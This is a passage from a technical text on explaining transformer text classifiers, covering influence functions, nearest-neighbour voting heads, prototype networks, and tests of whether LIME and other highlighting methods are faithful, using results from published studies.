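Influence estimates are often inaccurate in deep networks, so a disagreement with them does not necessarily count against the neighbours. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for logistic regression, and reported good results for a small image network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks. For one difficult handwritten digit, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50, which has about 25 million.

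The correlation also depended on the training settings and the test input. In a tiny network for classifying flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for an image with a typical loss. Basu and colleagues tested only images and tables, so their figures do not apply directly to BERT. But BERT is larger than any network they tested, and its loss does not meet the formula's assumptions either.

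Part of the problem may be the reference that researchers compare the estimates with. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. When Basu and colleagues then continued training with all the images included, the loss on one test image still changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image. To save time, they had also continued from the finished weights after each removal instead of retraining from scratch, though both methods gave similar results in their smaller experiments. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* objects that such a test may measure the effect of the extra training steps. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the validation procedures and considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

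A low correlation with influence estimates therefore doesn't show that the neighbours are wrong. Retraining is the only way to test which of the two rankings is right, and the results for BERT are mixed so far. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' NLI test, removing the 50 nearest examples by Euclidean distance had more effect than removing the 50 with the highest estimated influence, but the reverse was true when 500 examples were removed.

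## Letting the nearest neighbours make the decision

Removal tests on an ordinary classifier take many training runs and often give unclear results. If the classifier can be changed, replacing its classification head with a nearest-neighbour vote avoids the need for these tests. The transformer still turns the text into an embedding, but the prediction is the most common label among the k nearest training examples, or the label with the most weight if closer examples count for more. The examples shown with a prediction are therefore the ones that determined it.

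The nearest neighbours explain only the new classifier. If a website has already deleted a comment because of the original head's prediction, a vote among neighbours cannot explain that deletion, even if it gives the same answer. The embedding also remains unexplained, so the reader still cannot tell why the jogging woman counts as close to the sleeping man. If the transformer has learned a shortcut, that shortcut still affects which examples are close, and therefore the vote.

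### What replacing the head costs

Su and colleagues call the replacement a wrapper box. They tested it on e-SNLI, with about 549,000 training pairs, and on 9,900 statements from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written English sentences that people had rated for toxicity. They fine-tuned three transformers as usual, averaged the token vectors just before the head, and gave the five nearest examples by Euclidean distance one vote each. Other small values of k, from 1 to 9, gave similar results. The accuracies, in percent, were:

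| Model | ToxiGen, original head | ToxiGen, vote | e-SNLI, original head | e-SNLI, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85 | 81.59 | 90.28 | 90.39 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77 | 83.73 | 91.75 | 90.98 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38 | 81.38 | 90.85 | 90.23 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. With DeBERTa on e-SNLI, the head is wrong on 8.25% of the test pairs and the vote on 9.02%, so they could disagree on between 0.8% and 17.3% of the pairs.

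The vote may also change the balance of errors. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, the vote caught 68.3% of the toxic statements and the head caught 73.9%, though the vote raised fewer false alarms. Su and colleagues report this drop as significant (p = 0.007). That p-value fits a sample of all 940 test statements, but only the 284 toxic ones count here, and the same test with 284 gives about 0.14. The drop, which amounts to 16 statements, is therefore weak evidence that the vote misses more toxic content. A moderator should still check the share of toxic statements caught on their own data, because overall accuracy would not show the drop.

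The vote is accurate because fine-tuning has sorted the embeddings by class. When Su and colleagues grouped DeBERTa's e-SNLI embeddings into three clusters, 97% of the pairs in one cluster were contradictions. Assigning each input to the nearest of the three cluster centres lowered accuracy by only 0.84 points. Almost any sensible rule is about as accurate on embeddings like these, so the vote's accuracy is little evidence that the particular neighbours are informative.

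Su and colleagues also tried embeddings from large language models that they had not fine-tuned. When prompted, Mistral 7B answered 71.0% of a sample of e-SNLI pairs correctly, and a neighbour vote on its embeddings got 80.2%. The vote had 10,000 labelled examples and the prompt had none, so this isn't a fair comparison of decision rules. The neighbours may also be less useful to a reader. To get good accuracy, they first fitted a logistic regression and then searched for examples with similar class scores, which need not have anything else in common.

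### Training the embeddings for the vote

Halder, Krapac and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Specific Embeddings for Ante-Hoc Explainable Text Classification*, trained BERT for neighbour voting from the start. They trained it on pairs of texts to produce embeddings with a cosine similarity of 1 if the labels matched and 0 if they differed. Across six datasets of questions, reviews and articles, the vote's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below to 0.8 points above that of BERT with an ordinary classification head. The comparison lacks an obvious control, a vote using embeddings from ordinary fine-tuning. Judging by the wrapper-box results, that might have been about as accurate.

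A clearer benefit is that the vote can handle new classes without retraining. Halder and colleagues trained a model on news articles without the "World" category, then added the "World" articles to the index. Accuracy over all four categories rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, compared with 93.6% for a model trained on all four. An ordinary classification head would have needed a new output and further training.

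Pulling all texts of a class together still preserved some of the differences that make one neighbour more relevant than another. With embeddings trained on six broad types of question, a vote among the nearest neighbours predicted which of 50 finer types a question belonged to with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% after training on the finer types.

### Examples used and examples shown

The explanation is complete only if the reader sees every example that voted. Halder and colleagues chose k, the number of voting neighbours, by validation accuracy, which gave 3 for the finer question types but 95 for Yelp reviews. Those reviews average 136 words, so a complete explanation of one prediction would be about 13,000 words long.

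Suppose that 15 neighbours vote on the sleeping man, nine for contradiction and six for neutral, but that two of the nearest three are neutral. The classifier outputs contradiction, while a display of three examples suggests neutral. There are several ways to deal with this, and each gives something up:

| Examples that vote | Examples shown | Prediction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | All 15 | Contradiction | Too much to read |
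| 15 | Nearest 3 | Contradiction | The examples appear to support neutral |
| 15 | Nearest 3 labelled contradiction | Contradiction | The reader doesn't see the disagreement |
| 3 | All 3 | Neutral | Fewer votes may lower accuracy |

Su and colleagues suggest that showing examples that match the prediction may be more intuitive when the two majorities differ. This is the label filter discussed earlier. Showing the three nearest examples with a count of all the votes hides less from the reader.

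The vote sometimes conflicts with the label of the nearest training example. One ToxiGen statement was that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. Annotators considered it harmful, but the vote classified it as benign. The nearest training example contained almost the same claim about society's obligations and was labelled "harmful", so by itself it would seem a strange reason for the prediction.

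A display can also show just enough examples to settle the vote. With 15 equal votes, eight for one label guarantee the result, and with five, three are enough. If the votes are weighted, the number needed depends on the temperature. In the earlier example with three neighbours, the nearest one alone is enough at T = 1 but not at T = 4.

Even a few neighbours may be hard to interpret if the texts are long or technical. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) describes this problem for high-dimensional data and uses explanations based on input features instead. For text, one can run LIME on the neighbours' vote rather than on the classification head. A weighted vote works better for this, because with five equal votes a class's share can take only six values, and deleting a word often leaves it unchanged.

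### What happens when the voters are removed

Removing an example from the index requires no retraining, so Su and colleagues could test removals in under a second per input. Using DeBERTa's embeddings, they deleted the nearest examples with the predicted label one at a time and recounted the vote until the prediction changed. This worked for every input, with a median of 211 deletions on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. The influence-based search by Yang, Jain and Wallace, applied to logistic regression on the same embeddings, reversed about 27% of predictions on ToxiGen and fewer than 1% on e-SNLI, although its threshold was designed for two classes.

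The perfect success rate follows from the voting rule, because once all examples with the predicted label are gone, another label must win. The number of deletions is more informative. With two classes and five votes, the prediction changes when three of the five nearest remaining examples belong to the other class. A median of 211 deletions therefore means that the third-nearest example of the other class was typically the 216th neighbour overall. The classifier used the five examples that voted, but its decision usually did not depend on having them, because if they were deleted, the next five would vote the same way.

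Su and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed throughout the test. They had fine-tuned the transformer on all the training texts, including those they later deleted, so the deleted texts still affected the positions of the input and its remaining neighbours. The test therefore shows how the vote changes without certain examples, but not what a system that had never seen them would predict. If someone successfully objects to a training example, deleting it from the index removes its vote immediately, but removing its effect on the embeddings requires training the transformer again.

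### Using neighbours only when the head is unsure

Rajani and colleagues use the head's prediction when its highest probability is above a threshold τ, and otherwise use the weighted vote of the neighbours described earlier. They chose τ on validation data. ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is the set of pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models.

| Dataset | Model | τ | Accuracy, head only | Accuracy with neighbours |
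|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 1,666 original pairs | BERT | 0.74 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| SNLI, 1,666 original pairs | RoBERTa | 0.55 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SNLI, augmented | BERT | 0.53 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| SNLI, augmented | RoBERTa | 0.40 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| ANLI | BERT | 0.95 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| ANLI | RoBERTa | 0.96 | 44.4 | 47.9 |

With three classes, the highest probability is always at least a third, so a threshold of 0.40 affects only predictions that are almost evenly split. With a threshold of 0.96, the neighbours decide all but the head's most confident predictions. The neighbours added little except for RoBERTa on ANLI, where they brought a large gain. That gain came at the 0.96 threshold, and the head alone was just 11 points better than guessing.

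Gains on one kind of example can also hide losses on another. On HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, the neighbours raised BERT's accuracy on one kind of non-entailment from 18.2% to 24.6%. But its overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so the neighbours must have made it misclassify a similar number of entailment pairs that it had got right without them.

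In this hybrid, the neighbours determine the label below the threshold, but above it they are only similar examples found after the decision. A display that presents both kinds in the same way will mislead people about one of them. Showing every neighbour that voted is also impractical on ANLI, where 64 vote and the premises are several sentences long.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks reduce the number of comparisons by learning a small set of vectors, called prototypes, and classifying a text by its similarity to them. Because people can't read these vectors, *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows the training examples closest to the most influential prototypes. These examples are less directly linked to the classifier's decision than the neighbours in a neighbour vote.

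ProtoLens, the network Wei and Zhu (2024) present in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, finds the short passage of a review that best fits each prototype, measures the similarity, and feeds all the similarities into a logistic regression. In one positive film review, "highly entertaining flick" had a similarity of 0.708 to a prototype with a weight of 0.985, which added about 0.70 to the positive score. A reader can check that multiplication but not the similarity. In a negative review, ProtoLens matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours", with a similarity of 0.676, to a prototype illustrated by people who had to force themselves to sit through a film. The passage by itself expresses no such reluctance.

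ProtoLens beat all the models it was compared with on five review datasets, but the comparison was not very demanding. On IMDB film reviews, the transformer baseline scored 84.6%, lower than a simple word-count model at 87.7%. ProtoLens scored 90.3%, while the ordinary BERT classifier of Halder and colleagues reached 92.9% on IMDB, though perhaps with different training data. It is therefore too early to conclude that using prototypes does not reduce accuracy.

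Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoSiTex*, call their network "semi-interpretable" because its embeddings and attention remain opaque. They use Gemini, a large language model, to summarise the training passages nearest each prototype. These summaries are easier to read, but the classifier does not use them to make its decisions.

As with neighbours, showing only the strongest prototypes can mislead. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, give the example of an image classifier with five prototypes for two kinds of penguin. One image matches the "royal beak" prototype with a strength of 8, and the class scores are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. A second image matches that prototype equally well but also matches two emperor prototypes with strengths of 6 and 7. This raises the emperor score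 to 137, so the classifier labels the image an emperor penguin. The explanation "because it has a royal beak" fits both images, although the classifier labels them differently. Soria and colleagues therefore add information about the other prototypes until the explanation guarantees the prediction.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, extend the approach to text generation, with models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Their design, PRISM, splits the final embedding into a few prototypes and a remainder:

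h = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r

Here pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its strength and r is the remainder that the prototypes don't capture. Because the output layer is linear, each part contributes separately to the scores. On average, PRISM models outperformed matched ordinary models or came within 2.5 points of them. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08, while removing the remainder raised it by 0.64. The model's predictions depended mostly on the prototypes, but an explanation that lists only prototypes omits the remainder's effect.

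Ley and colleagues also tried adding prototypes to a finished model. The average similarity between a prototype and the nearest real embedding was then at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained the model and prototypes together. Anyone adding prototypes to an existing classifier should therefore check that each one lies close to actual training texts before using those texts to explain it.

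### When to replace the head

A neighbour vote is a good choice for a new system whose users may need to contest its decisions. They can point to an example and dispute its label, and correcting that label changes the vote immediately. The vote also suits tasks with short texts and frequently changing classes. It is a poor choice when the training data is private, because a faithful explanation has to show that data. It also gives only coarse probabilities unless the votes are weighted.

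Explaining the original head is the only option when it has already made the decisions under review, or when nobody is allowed to change it. If the main concern is a shortcut in the embedding, replacing the head won't help, and editing the input is a better way to test for one.

Before switching, developers should compare the two classifiers on validation data, including their accuracy for each class and how often they agree. High agreement does not justify using the head's decisions while presenting the vote's neighbours as the reasons for them. The vote would then be a surrogate, like the prototype network that Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) trained to imitate large language models in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*. That network matched the language models' classifications 89.6% of the time, so it gave a different class for about one input in ten. Even where the classes matched, the language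 model may have reached its answer in another way.

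## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the decision

LIME's linear model is also a surrogate, so the words it highlights may not be the ones that drove the classifier's decision. Other highlighting methods often pick different words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which one method scores the name "Eastwood" highest of all the words and LIME scores it lowest. A developer who suspected that BERT had linked certain names to a label could not tell whether this sentence supported the suspicion.

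### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two standard tests in 2020. Let x be the text, ŷ the class that the classifier predicts for it, and r the set of highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

If the highlighted words drove the decision, comprehensiveness should be high, because removing those words should weaken the decision. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because the words should support the decision on their own.

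The sleeping-man pair has a probability of 0.786 for contradiction. If an explanation highlights "inspects" and "sleeping", the first test runs the classifier on "A man the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and "The man is". The second runs it on "inspects" and "sleeping" alone. For a classifier that relies almost entirely on "sleeping", the results might be:

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
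|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspects, sleeping | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.486 | 0.066 |
| uniform, sleeping | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.496 | 0.076 |
| inspects, uniform | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.016 | 0.426 |

The third explanation clearly fails. The first passes even though it highlights "inspects", which this classifier ignores, because one decisive word is enough to give the whole set good scores. Testing whether "inspects" should be highlighted requires deleting it on its own. Longer highlights also tend to score better because they remove or keep more of the text, so a fair comparison uses the same number of highlighted words for every method.

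Researchers use several versions of these tests. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) counts only whether the predicted class changes, and averages the results over different numbers of words. A fall in the probability of contradiction from 0.786 to 0.40 would not count if contradiction were still the most probable class. Sufficiency here is the share of predictions that stay the same, so a higher score is better.

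Low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that a highlight is wrong, because the remaining words may be enough to support the same class. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) looked for the single word in each text whose removal most lowered the probability of the predicted class. Removing that word changed the predicted sentiment of only 34% of texts with one language model and 30% with a larger one. Hardly any other one-word explanation could have done better, because they had chosen each word for its effect on the prediction.

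### Why these tests favour deletion

The simplest highlighting method, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn and scores the word by the drop in probability. That drop is also the word's comprehensiveness, so leave-one-out gets the best possible result on the one-word test, however the classifier processes intact sentences.

LIME matches the deletion test less closely because it deletes many words at once, but its weights still come from the classifier's outputs on sentences with words missing. If BERT gives an odd output because a sentence is broken, LIME attributes that output to the missing words, and the deletion test then confirms that attribution.

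Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, demonstrated how much this matters. They compared leave-one-out with input marginalisation, which replaces a word with BERT's suggestions for the gap and averages the classifier's outputs. One test deleted the most important words one at a time, until a fifth of the text was gone. The other replaced them with BERT's first suggestion. The scores are areas under the curve of the classifier's probability, so lower is better:

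| Test | Dataset | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | SST-2 (film sentences) | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Deletion | e-SNLI | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| BERT replacement | SST-2 | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| BERT replacement | e-SNLI | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method scored best on the test that removed words the way that method does. An earlier paper reported that input marginalisation was better, but it used only the BERT-replacement test. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle.

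The tests are still useful for LIME because its weights estimate how removing words changes the classifier's output, and comprehensiveness checks those estimates fairly directly. But comprehensiveness can't show that LIME is better than a method that estimates something else, or that the classifier uses a word in the same way when the sentence is complete.

### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to avoid testing a classifier on damaged inputs when it was trained only on intact ones. For text, the procedure is to score the words in every training and test example with the highlighting method, delete the highest-scoring 10% from each example, train a new classifier on the shortened training texts, and measure its accuracy on the shortened test set. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted words were important.

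Pham and colleagues ran this test on SST-2 with BERT. They also tested two versions of LIME that fill the gaps in each sample with BERT's suggestions, one of them using a BERT that they had further trained on film sentences. The figures are average accuracies of five retrained classifiers, in percent, compared with 92.62 when no words were missing:

| Words deleted according to | 10% | 20% | 30% |
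|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 |
| LIME | 75.51 | 75.30 | 77.45 |
| LIME with BERT | 73.99 | 72.22 | 70.82 |
| LIME with further-trained BERT | 74.15 | 70.85 | 70.48 |

All the methods did far better than random choice, so the words LIME weights highly carry information about the label. But LIME did worse than leave-one-out, even though LIME used 1,000 samples per text and leave-one-out needs only one classifier call per word.

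In the LIME row, accuracy rose by about two points when the share of deleted words went from 20% to 30%, even though the texts contained less information. The five classifiers varied too little for this to be chance. One possible reason is that the deletions reveal the label. LIME gives high weights to words that support the prediction, so "dull at first but wonderful" loses "wonderful", while "wonderful at first but dull" loses "dull". A retrained classifier can learn that a leftover "dull" means a positive review.

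The original classifier would never have learned that rule. ROAR's basic weakness is that the retrained model is a different model and may use different words. Suppose that "superb" and "masterpiece" appear in every positive review and in no negative one, and that the original classifier uses only "superb". Perfectly faithful highlights would mark "superb". After its deletion, the new classifier would use "masterpiece" instead and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give the perfect highlights the worst possible score. ROAR measures how much information the highlighted words carry about the label that the remaining words don't, which is related to what the original model used but not identical to it.

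ROAR also evaluates a highlighting method as a whole, so it can't test an individual explanation. On the full SNLI training set, LIME with its default 5,000 samples would need about 2.75 billion classifier calls before retraining could start.

### LIME with the gaps filled in

The two BERT-assisted versions address unnatural perturbations. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 points on three datasets, while LIME's samples lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Using BERT to fill the gaps left by deleted words therefore has more room to help in LIME than in leave-one-out, where they found no benefit.

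In the table, LIME with BERT beats plain LIME at every level of deletion. It also did so when the ROAR test replaced words instead of deleting them, although the gap at 30% was only 0.09 points. These results are better evidence for rewriting than the LIME-LLM comparison, which scored explanations by their agreement with people. Using BERT did not improve that kind of score, as plain LIME's F1 against human highlights was 0.568 and the two assisted versions scored 0.557.

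Filling the gap left by a removed word can also distort that word's score, because BERT may put the same word back. In one e-SNLI example, the premise mentions people preparing hot air balloons, and the hypothesis says they are preparing cars for racing. When "hot" is removed, BERT restores it with probability 0.9997. Input marginalisation then compares the text with itself and gives "hot" a score near zero, whether or not the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times.

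BERT restored the exact missing word in 49% of cases on film sentences and 59% on e-SNLI. This must also happen when LIME uses BERT to replace words, though less often because LIME removes many words at once and leaves BERT less context. When BERT restores a word, LIME records it as absent even though the classifier still receives it, which pulls the word's weight towards zero. A program can avoid this by recording the word as present in those samples.

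### Planting a word that decides the label

The tests so far have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Bastings and colleagues created one by training classifiers to rely on tokens that they had planted. The simplest version of their procedure is:

1. Add two made-up tokens, #0 and #1, to the vocabulary.
2. Copy some training texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each, and change the label to match the token. These copies make the training set 20% larger.
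3. Train one classifier on the enlarged set and another on the original set.
4. Test both on texts that all contain a planted token. The first classifier should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than guessing.
5. Run the highlighting method on the first classifier and check whether the planted token ranks first.

The fourth step shows that the classifier uses the token. The BERT classifiers with planted tokens labeled at least 99.7% of these test texts correctly, compared with 50% for the classifiers without them. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the classifiers had still learned the real task.

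Two harder rules involve a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" rule, #0 or #1 decides the label only if a third token is also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, both tokens appear and the first one decides the label. For these rules, some ordinary training texts also contained a single planted token and kept their labels, so that one token alone would not be informative. The score is precision, the share of the planted tokens that rank at the top:

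precision = (planted tokens among the k highest-ranked) / k

Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the pairs. The results for BERT on film sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity were:

| Rule | Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | LIME | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Single token | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
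| Token in context | LIME | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Token in context | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Ordered pair | LIME | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Ordered pair | Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The gradient norm measures how strongly a small change in a token's input vector would change the output. It has no sign, so a word that counts heavily against the predicted class ranks at the top by gradient norm and at the bottom by LIME. This may have happened to "Eastwood", in which case the two methods didn't really disagree.

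LIME found the single token almost every time. This is the best evidence that it can recover a known cause in a transformer, and it covers a common case in practice, where a classifier has learned to treat one word as decisive. LIME did worse when the effect of one token depended on another, as expected from a linear surrogate. Its precision of 0.59 means that its top two places held an average of 1.18 of the two tokens. In the toxicity comments, a reader would have had to go through an average of 77 tokens in LIME's ranking to find both, compared with 2 in the ranking by gradient norm.

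Bastings and colleagues got very similar results with test texts in which the planted tokens reversed the original label. They used these texts to check whether LIME had missed tokens because the rest of the text already supported the same label, so that removing the tokens changed little.

### What changes the ranking of methods

The gradient norm loses its advantage on LSTMs, where its precision for the two-token rules was 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.66 to 0.85 for LIME. For the single token in toxicity comments, the gradient norm scored 0.37 and LIME 1.00. A ranking of methods on one architecture therefore doesn't necessarily hold for another. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the shortcut connections between BERT's layers make its gradients less noisy.

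Small technical choices matter as much as the method. A gradient is a list of numbers for each token, which has to be reduced to a single score. On BERT, averaging the numbers instead of taking their vector length (L2 norm) lowered precision from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues believe this explains an earlier result of Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, whose highlighting method identified single tokens planted in sentences about films only 12% to 13% of the time.

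The number of samples and the placeholder for removed words affect LIME's results most. Its precision for a single token in toxicity comments rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, and using 3,000 brought little further gain. The placeholder had its largest effect on film sentences with the token-in-context rule. Replacing words with the tokenizer's unknown-word token gave 0.88, BERT's mask token gave 0.62, and deletion gave 0.63. Deletion, LIME's default, did worst on average.

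Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better than the mask token because it appears in the task's data, so fine-tuning keeps adjusting it. A classifier whose training data contains no unknown words may not show the same advantage, so both tokens are worth testing.

These figures come from one trained copy of each classifier, on English tasks with two classes. The planted tokens are also easier to find than real shortcuts because they have no meaning of their own and always decide the label, whereas "sleeping" only tends to indicate a label and competes with other evidence. A method that misses planted tokens is therefore unlikely to find real shortcuts, and even a method that finds them may miss weaker patterns.

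Developers can run the same test on their own classifier, using the rule that worries them most. For NLI, they could plant one token in the premise and another in the hypothesis and make the label depend on both. This would imitate a real contradiction more closely than any of the three rules. The second classifier, trained without planted tokens, helps detect false alarms. If LIME also ranks #0 first for that classifier, the token's high rank is little evidence of what the first classifier learned.

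### LIME in comparative studies

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared LIME with several other methods on BERT and two older kinds of network. They masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. Lower areas are better. The averages over five BERT classifiers were:

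| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient × input, average | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |

Occlusion replaces one word at a time with zeros. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the word's vector. The last two rows differ only in how they combine the resulting numbers into one score, and this choice again mattered more than the difference between most methods.

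LIME beat random scores on e-SNLI and tweets but not on film reviews, where no method was clearly better than random. The reviews averaged 835 tokens, and long reviews usually contain many words that point to the same label. Masking the top tenth may therefore leave plenty of evidence, so the test may not be very informative about any method. LIME's results also varied a lot between the five classifiers, with a standard deviation of 10.8 on e-SNLI, compared with 2.3 for the gradient norm.

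LIME and occlusion both work by removing words, yet they scored worse than gradients in a test that also removes words, so the bias Pham and colleagues describe is not strong enough to determine the result of every comparison. But the two studies conflict, because occlusion was barely better than random here, while leave-one-out did well in *Double Trouble*. The second study stopped at 20% of the words, which may explain part of the difference.

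Atanasova and colleagues combined faithfulness with four other properties into an overall score. On e-SNLI with BERT, LIME had the highest overall score, 0.809, despite its mediocre faithfulness. One of its strengths was that its weights gave a good indication of how confident the classifier was. This useful property follows almost directly from LIME's method, which fits the weights to the classifier's probabilities. Only the faithfulness score is relevant to which words drove a decision.

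More recent comparisons have mostly left LIME out. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein tested Shapley values (the scores that SHAP estimates), attention weights and integrated gradients on BERT and BART, using SNLI and a fact-checking dataset. They applied each technique to single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases that connect the two texts, removing the same number of words each time. Single words did best on comprehensiveness, and pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency. Removing a few scattered words can therefore change a prediction that those words alone would not support. In the sleeping man example, this would mean looking at "inspects the uniform" together with "is sleeping" before concluding that the highlights explain the answer.

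Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created test cases where the word behind the answer is known, without planting anything in training. They gave language models passages that contradict what the models had memorised, such as one saying that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should rank that word first. Across five language models and four datasets, every highlighting method became less accurate as the passages grew longer.

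When there were two passages, all the methods were biased by position. Integrated gradients and feature ablation tended to favour the passage nearer the question, while attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Feature ablation, which masks one token at a time, is the method in the study most similar to LIME. The most accurate method used attention heads that the researchers had already identified as important for using the passage. These models generate text, so the figures may not apply to a BERT classifier, but the effect of length matches what Bastings and colleagues found on long reviews.

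This test did not include the gradient norm, which did so well on BERT. Integrated gradients, the gradient method that did poorly here, had also been unreliable on BERT, where its best version found between 47% and 99% of the planted tokens. Sun, whose 2026 thesis includes both studies, holds that no single metric is sufficient for all tasks.

### Small rewordings

If two sentences mean the same thing and get the same prediction, most people would expect similar explanations. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* tested this by searching for synonym replacements that change LIME's word ranking as much as possible. The search kept the top-ranked words and the predicted class unchanged, and replaced at most a tenth of the words, or three in short texts. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers,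 but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh.

Because LIME's ranking also varies between runs on the same text, the fair comparison is with a simple rerun. The figures below are for BERT and give the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top:

| Texts | Top words compared | Rerun, same text | Random synonyms | Chosen synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
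| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Short sentences | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

On film reviews, rerunning LIME on the same text replaced 17% of the top words, and swapping in the most damaging synonyms raised this to 28%. More than half of the change seen after rewording was therefore sampling noise. Random synonyms, which are closer to how two customers' descriptions of the same problem would differ, added only 3 points to the 17%.

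Replacing words with synonyms also made the texts less fluent. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was about twice as high for the reworded film reviews as for the originals, and about four times as high for the symptom descriptions. Some words changed rank because LIME treats repeated words as one. In one tweet, the search changed "think" to "thinking", which already occurred elsewhere in the text, and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first.

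The classifier may also cause part of the instability. The search had to preserve the predicted class but not the probabilities, and a classifier can predict the same class from different words. If BERT relies on "joint" in one wording and hardly at all in the other, a faithful explanation has to change. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* does not establish how much of the instability comes from the classifier, but across three classifiers, the same search moved the top words of film reviews least for DistilBERT and most for RoBERTa.

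To separate the two causes, one can average LIME's weights over ten runs for each wording. If "joint" still has clearly different weights, one can delete it from both versions and compare the drops in probability. Equal drops would suggest that LIME caused the difference in weights. Unequal drops, such as 0.30 and 0.05, would mean that the classifier itself treats the wordings differently. In that case, LIME would have revealed a weakness in the classifier that a more stable explanation method would have hidden.

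Atanasova and colleagues allow for this in their consistency test by checking whether explanations are similar when the classifier's internal activations are similar, rather than assuming that similar texts should get similar explanations. The correlation was low to moderate for LIME and the gradient methods.

### Classifiers designed to mislead LIME

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the reader of the explanation. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed, for tabular data, that a classifier's owner can design it to mislead LIME. The classifier behaves differently on LIME's altered copies than on real inputs, so LIME accurately describes its behaviour on the copies but not on the real inputs. A lender could discriminate against applicants while LIME attributed the decisions to something harmless.

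The deception is possible because many of LIME's samples look nothing like real data, especially texts with half their words missing. A developer who trained the classifier has little reason to worry about this, but an outside auditor who can only submit texts and read the predictions shouldn't treat LIME highlights as proof that the classifier ignores, say, a person's nationality. A safer test is to change the nationality in complete, ordinary sentences and compare the predictions, because the classifier can't easily distinguish those sentences from its usual input.

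## Testing whether people can predict the model from the explanations

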